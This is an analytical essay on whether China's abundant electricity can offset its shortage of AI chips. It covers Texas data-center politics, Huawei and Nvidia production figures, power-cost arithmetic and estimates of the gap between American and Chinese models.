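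Public opposition has grown much as Wang feared. One complaint is that data centers raise electricity bills, but the evidence is mixed. New users can lower everyone's rates by sharing the cost of the existing grid, or raise them by forcing the utility to expand it. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that found prices rose less from 2020 to 2025 in several states with many data centers, including Virginia, than in the country as a whole.

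In early 2026, wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher than a year before, though they may have changed since. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers, while some observers instead blame forecasts by PJM, the regional grid operator. Either way, households there have some reason to worry.

Texas shows how quickly political support for data centers can weaken. About a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is there, and in November 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, called the state "the epicenter of AI development." By August 2026 he was telling regulators and the grid operator to stop approving connections for data centers until they had finished an audit, according to Webb's *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (2026). KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause'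 on data center approvals* (2026) found that the order could delay about 300 large projects but would not affect many others. In September, with an election approaching, Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits, according to Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026).

He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to go further. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) confirms that she pledged an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passes protections for residents. She wants companies to prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water, and she would end the companies' subsidies. In an August poll of registered Texas voters, 57 percent opposed a data center in their community and 30 percent supported one. On election day, voters in ten states voted on 41 measures about data centers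 and backed restrictions or bans in the vast majority of them.

In Texas a majority disliked data centers, and politicians of both parties responded. This weakens Cowen's side of the argument, because American speed has depended on developers being free to choose states that welcome them. It differs somewhat from the obstruction Wang describes in *Breakneck*, where a wealthy minority hires lawyers to stop projects that would benefit most people.

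The freeze is not yet in force. Texas regulators resumed reviewing environmental permits in November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), and Hinojosa does not take office until January. Her pledge covers new permits, so companies that already have theirs could presumably keep building.

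## Can China turn its electricity into computing power?

Rui Ma argues in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently* that American companies have good chips but too little power to run them, while Chinese companies have plenty of power but chips that use it inefficiently.

Optimists about China think it can make up for its weaker chips by running more of them. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, builds its systems this way. According to a Weijin Research article translated by Rui Ma, people saw one of these systems as a classic case of "trading electricity for compute." Wang expects Chinese labs to stay close behind American ones, but he doesn't attribute this to cheap power. He also writes in his letter that data centers may not remain an American advantage, partly because Trump has been "generous with selling close-to-leading chips to Beijing."

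Critics think spare electricity does little for China until it can make or buy enough chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projects that the gap will reach seventeen times by 2027. The critics have the stronger case at present, mainly because Huawei makes so few chips.

### How much power Chinese data centers use

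Internet data services used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, according to official figures in *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua. That was 44 percent more than a year earlier, but only about 1 percent of the electricity China used.

Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, expects data centers to use 774 TWh in 2030, nearly four times as much as now, according to *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. That implies about 200 TWh a year today, twice the official rate. The official category probably leaves out data centers that banks, telecom companies and government bodies run for themselves.

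China can supply the electricity. *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that an energy official expects national consumption to grow by about 600 TWh a year from 2026 to 2030. Under Wood Mackenzie's forecast, data centers would account for roughly a fifth of that growth.

China seems more likely to run short of chips than of electricity. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that 16,000 Huawei processors draw about 23 MW, or 1.4 kW each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which would draw about 2.2 GW at that rate. The solar panels China adds in a single year have an average output nearly twenty times that.

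Wood Mackenzie's forecast implies another 65 GW of constant demand, enough to run 45 million such chips, which Huawei would need thirty years to make at its current rate. Ordinary servers, cooling and imported chips will use some of that power, and Huawei will make more chips each year. Even so, the forecast seems to depend on China overcoming its chip shortage.

### Moving data centers west

Since early 2022, a government program called "East Data, West Computing" has encouraged companies to build data centers in western provinces, which have spare land, wind and sun. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. Weijin says industrial power in provinces such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou costs about 30 percent less than on the coast. Models can be trained almost anywhere, but work that needs an immediate response, such as financial trading, will stay near the eastern cities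 because signals take time to travel.

Beijing's June 2026 energy plan goes further and treats computing as a source of electricity demand that planners should connect to clean power. It introduces "green direct connection," in which a wind or solar farm directly supplies a user such as a data center. A demonstration project in Inner Mongolia pairs the Horinger data center cluster with its own wind, solar and storage station.

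Damien Ma thinks Beijing wants data centers to use up surplus renewable power (*Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, Carnegie China, 2026). The big western clusters are in the regions that waste the most wind and solar output because the grid can't absorb it. He also thinks Beijing wants to use more clean energy equipment at home because China's exports of it, which included a record 68 GW of solar panels in March 2026, are causing a backlash in advanced economies.

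Wang does not estimate how much of the surplus power data centers could use, and they may be able to use less than the map suggests. Solar surpluses come around noon, but AI chips are so expensive that their owners want to run them day and night. Operators can shift some work to sunny hours, but leaving chips idle for an hour costs more than the cheap power saves.

Chinese companies have also been slow to build. Damien Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American technology companies spent about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese ones. He suggests that Chinese companies spend less partly because they also use state-backed data centers. A shortage of chips to put in new buildings would also hold down their spending.

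### Spare capacity on paper

People who say China has solved its power problem often cite its spare capacity, which Goldman Sachs expects to be about 400 GW by 2030. The energy analyst David Fishman told Fortune in 2025 that China's reserve margin (capacity beyond peak demand) had never fallen below 80 to 100 percent.

On paper, the reserve is even larger. National demand reached a record 1,551 GW in July 2026, according to *China's power use rises 5.3% in H1, showing strong economic activity* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. China began the year with about 3,900 GW of capacity, about 2.5 times that peak.

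But wind and solar farms made up nearly half of the capacity, and they produce almost nothing on a still evening. The remaining plants had a capacity of roughly 2,050 GW, about a third more than peak demand. The true margin is smaller because some plants are always down for repairs and reservoirs can run low. Sichuan, Hubei and Hunan all set demand records in the same heat, so each had less power to spare for its neighbors.

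How much computing the 400 GW could power depends on which plants are idle. The data centers in Wood Mackenzie's forecast for 2030 would need 88 GW on average. Coal plants totaling 400 GW could supply several times that, while 400 GW of solar panels would average only about 56 GW. China still has a comfortable margin by American standards, and an ample one for the number of AI chips it has today.

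### What cheap electricity saves

A data center that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, about what American industry pays, the bill is $788 million. At 3 cents it is $263 million, a saving of $525 million a year.

The chips cost far more than the cheaper electricity saves. Cunningham's and Weijin's figures imply that an Nvidia system draws about 2 kilowatts per chip, so 1 GW can run roughly 500,000 chips. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's B300 at about $40,000, so that many would cost about $20 billion, or $4 billion a year if they last five years. The saving on electricity is about 13 percent of that annual cost, and a smaller share of the full cost, which includes buildings, networking and interest.

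The saving also shrinks if the Chinese chips need more energy. When power costs a third as much, the whole saving disappears once a chip uses three times the energy for the same work. And 3 cents may be too low a price. Weijin says subsidized power in the computing hubs costs slightly under 5.6 cents, against an American industrial average of 9.1 cents, and at those prices the saving is gone at 1.6 times the energy. (The same article puts the yearly power bill of a 1 GW data center at 8 to 9 billion yuan, which implies a price more than twice as high. Either one of the numbers is wrong or they describe different customers.)

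The table shows three comparisons under both pairs of prices. The first energy ratio comes from system specifications and the other two from Cunningham's model, so none was measured in a working data center.

| Huawei system and task | Nvidia system | Energy for the same work | Chinese power bill as a share of the American one, at 3 and 9 cents | The same, at 5.6 and 9.1 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
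| CloudMatrix 384, raw calculation | GB200 | 2.3 times | 77% | 142% |
| Ascend 910C, generating text | GB300 | about 3 times | 100% | 185% |
| Ascend 950DT, generating text | GB300 | about equal | 33% | 62% |

A Chinese operator using the 950DT, Huawei's newest chip, keeps the full saving from cheap electricity when a model is answering users. Generating text depends largely on how fast a chip can read the model from memory, and Huawei is closer to its rivals in memory speed than in calculation. Training depends more on calculation, and Cunningham estimates that a GB300 trains models eight to ten times as fast as either Ascend chip. If an Ascend draws 1.4 kilowatts and a GB300 about 2, training on an Ascend takes six or seven times as much energy, which is too much for even 3-cent power to offset.

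Buying enough Huawei chips would cost far more than cheap power saves. To match the peak speed of 500,000 Nvidia B300s, a company would need nearly 3.4 million Huawei 950DTs. At the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes, the 950DTs would cost about $67 billion, against $20 billion for the Nvidia chips. Cheaper electricity would take 90 years to make up the difference. To match the B300s at generating text, the company would need only about 1.5 million 950DTs, but Huawei will make 320,000 in 2026.

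### Why China is short of chips

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), which summarizes a study by Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips and Nvidia's at about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power.

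American export controls cause much of this gap. They keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC. The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that supply the processor with data. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before the ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Half of this year's Ascend chips use a slower kind of memory, and only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

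China's memory makers are expanding quickly, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei relied only on their high-bandwidth memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is less than Nvidia makes now.

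Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the programming tools for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

These figures cover one year's production at two companies, so they don't show how much computing power each country has. Nvidia sells to many countries, and American companies also use chips that Google designs. China has other chipmakers too, including Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 processors in 2025. Chinese companies also have Nvidia chips, although Huawei says they now buy more of Huawei's. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report of that claim, adds that Huawei admits Nvidia's share is hard to measure. Demand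 exceeds supply. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out by August and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

This is why Wang's remark about chip sales matters so much to his argument. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so about 900,000 H200s would match the computing power of Huawei's entire output for 2026. China could easily power them. Even Nvidia's whole production for the year, at 2 or 3 kilowatts per chip, would need 12 to 18 GW, at most about a quarter of what China expects to add to its electricity consumption in a single year. If Washington let China buy all the chips it wanted, China's power supply would become the advantage Wang describes.

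### Do better chips mean better models?

Chinese AI models lag American ones by far less than the twenty-five-fold gap in chip production might suggest. Estimates of the lag range from four months to as many as nine. The lower figure comes from a Mozilla report on open-weight models, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, and the higher one from Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

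Test scores in 2026 gave conflicting pictures of the AI gap between China and the US. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Later that month Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, made its tests harder by adding real software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished questions. China's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, dropped from fourth place to twelfth and now scores 47, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

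In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), Qi Ruifeng (2026) calls the new tests reasonable because they reward long, difficult work. If Qi is right, the earlier scores made Chinese models look closer to American ones than they were.

Chinese labs have kept up with less computing power partly by using it efficiently. American agencies also accuse six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Fortune that this isn't the only explanation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*). Neither explanation has much to do with cheap electricity.

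Algorithms also matter more than the gap in chips would suggest. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan also discloses that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Chinese companies can do training runs approaching that size. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations and that LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, took about 10^25. Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. With 50,000 950DTs, a lab could repeat Kimi K3's main training run in about 49 days, compared with five days on the same number of GB300s.

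But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model, with much of the rest going to experiments and smaller trial versions. A lab with few chips can try fewer ideas. It may also gain less from the good ones, because many algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient.

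Comparing only released models may also understate the American lead. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, and the newest is well ahead of Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chinese labs may have unreleased models too.

Wang cares at least as much about how widely a country uses AI, and Huawei's chips are better suited to running models than to training them. Cunningham thinks 16,000 Ascend chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current paid traffic. But demand is growing fast. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was processing 30 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) a day by September 2025, nearly double the figure four months earlier. If that growth continues, Chinese companies will need millions of chips to serve their users. Cheap power could then save them a lot of money if Huawei can make enough 950DTs.
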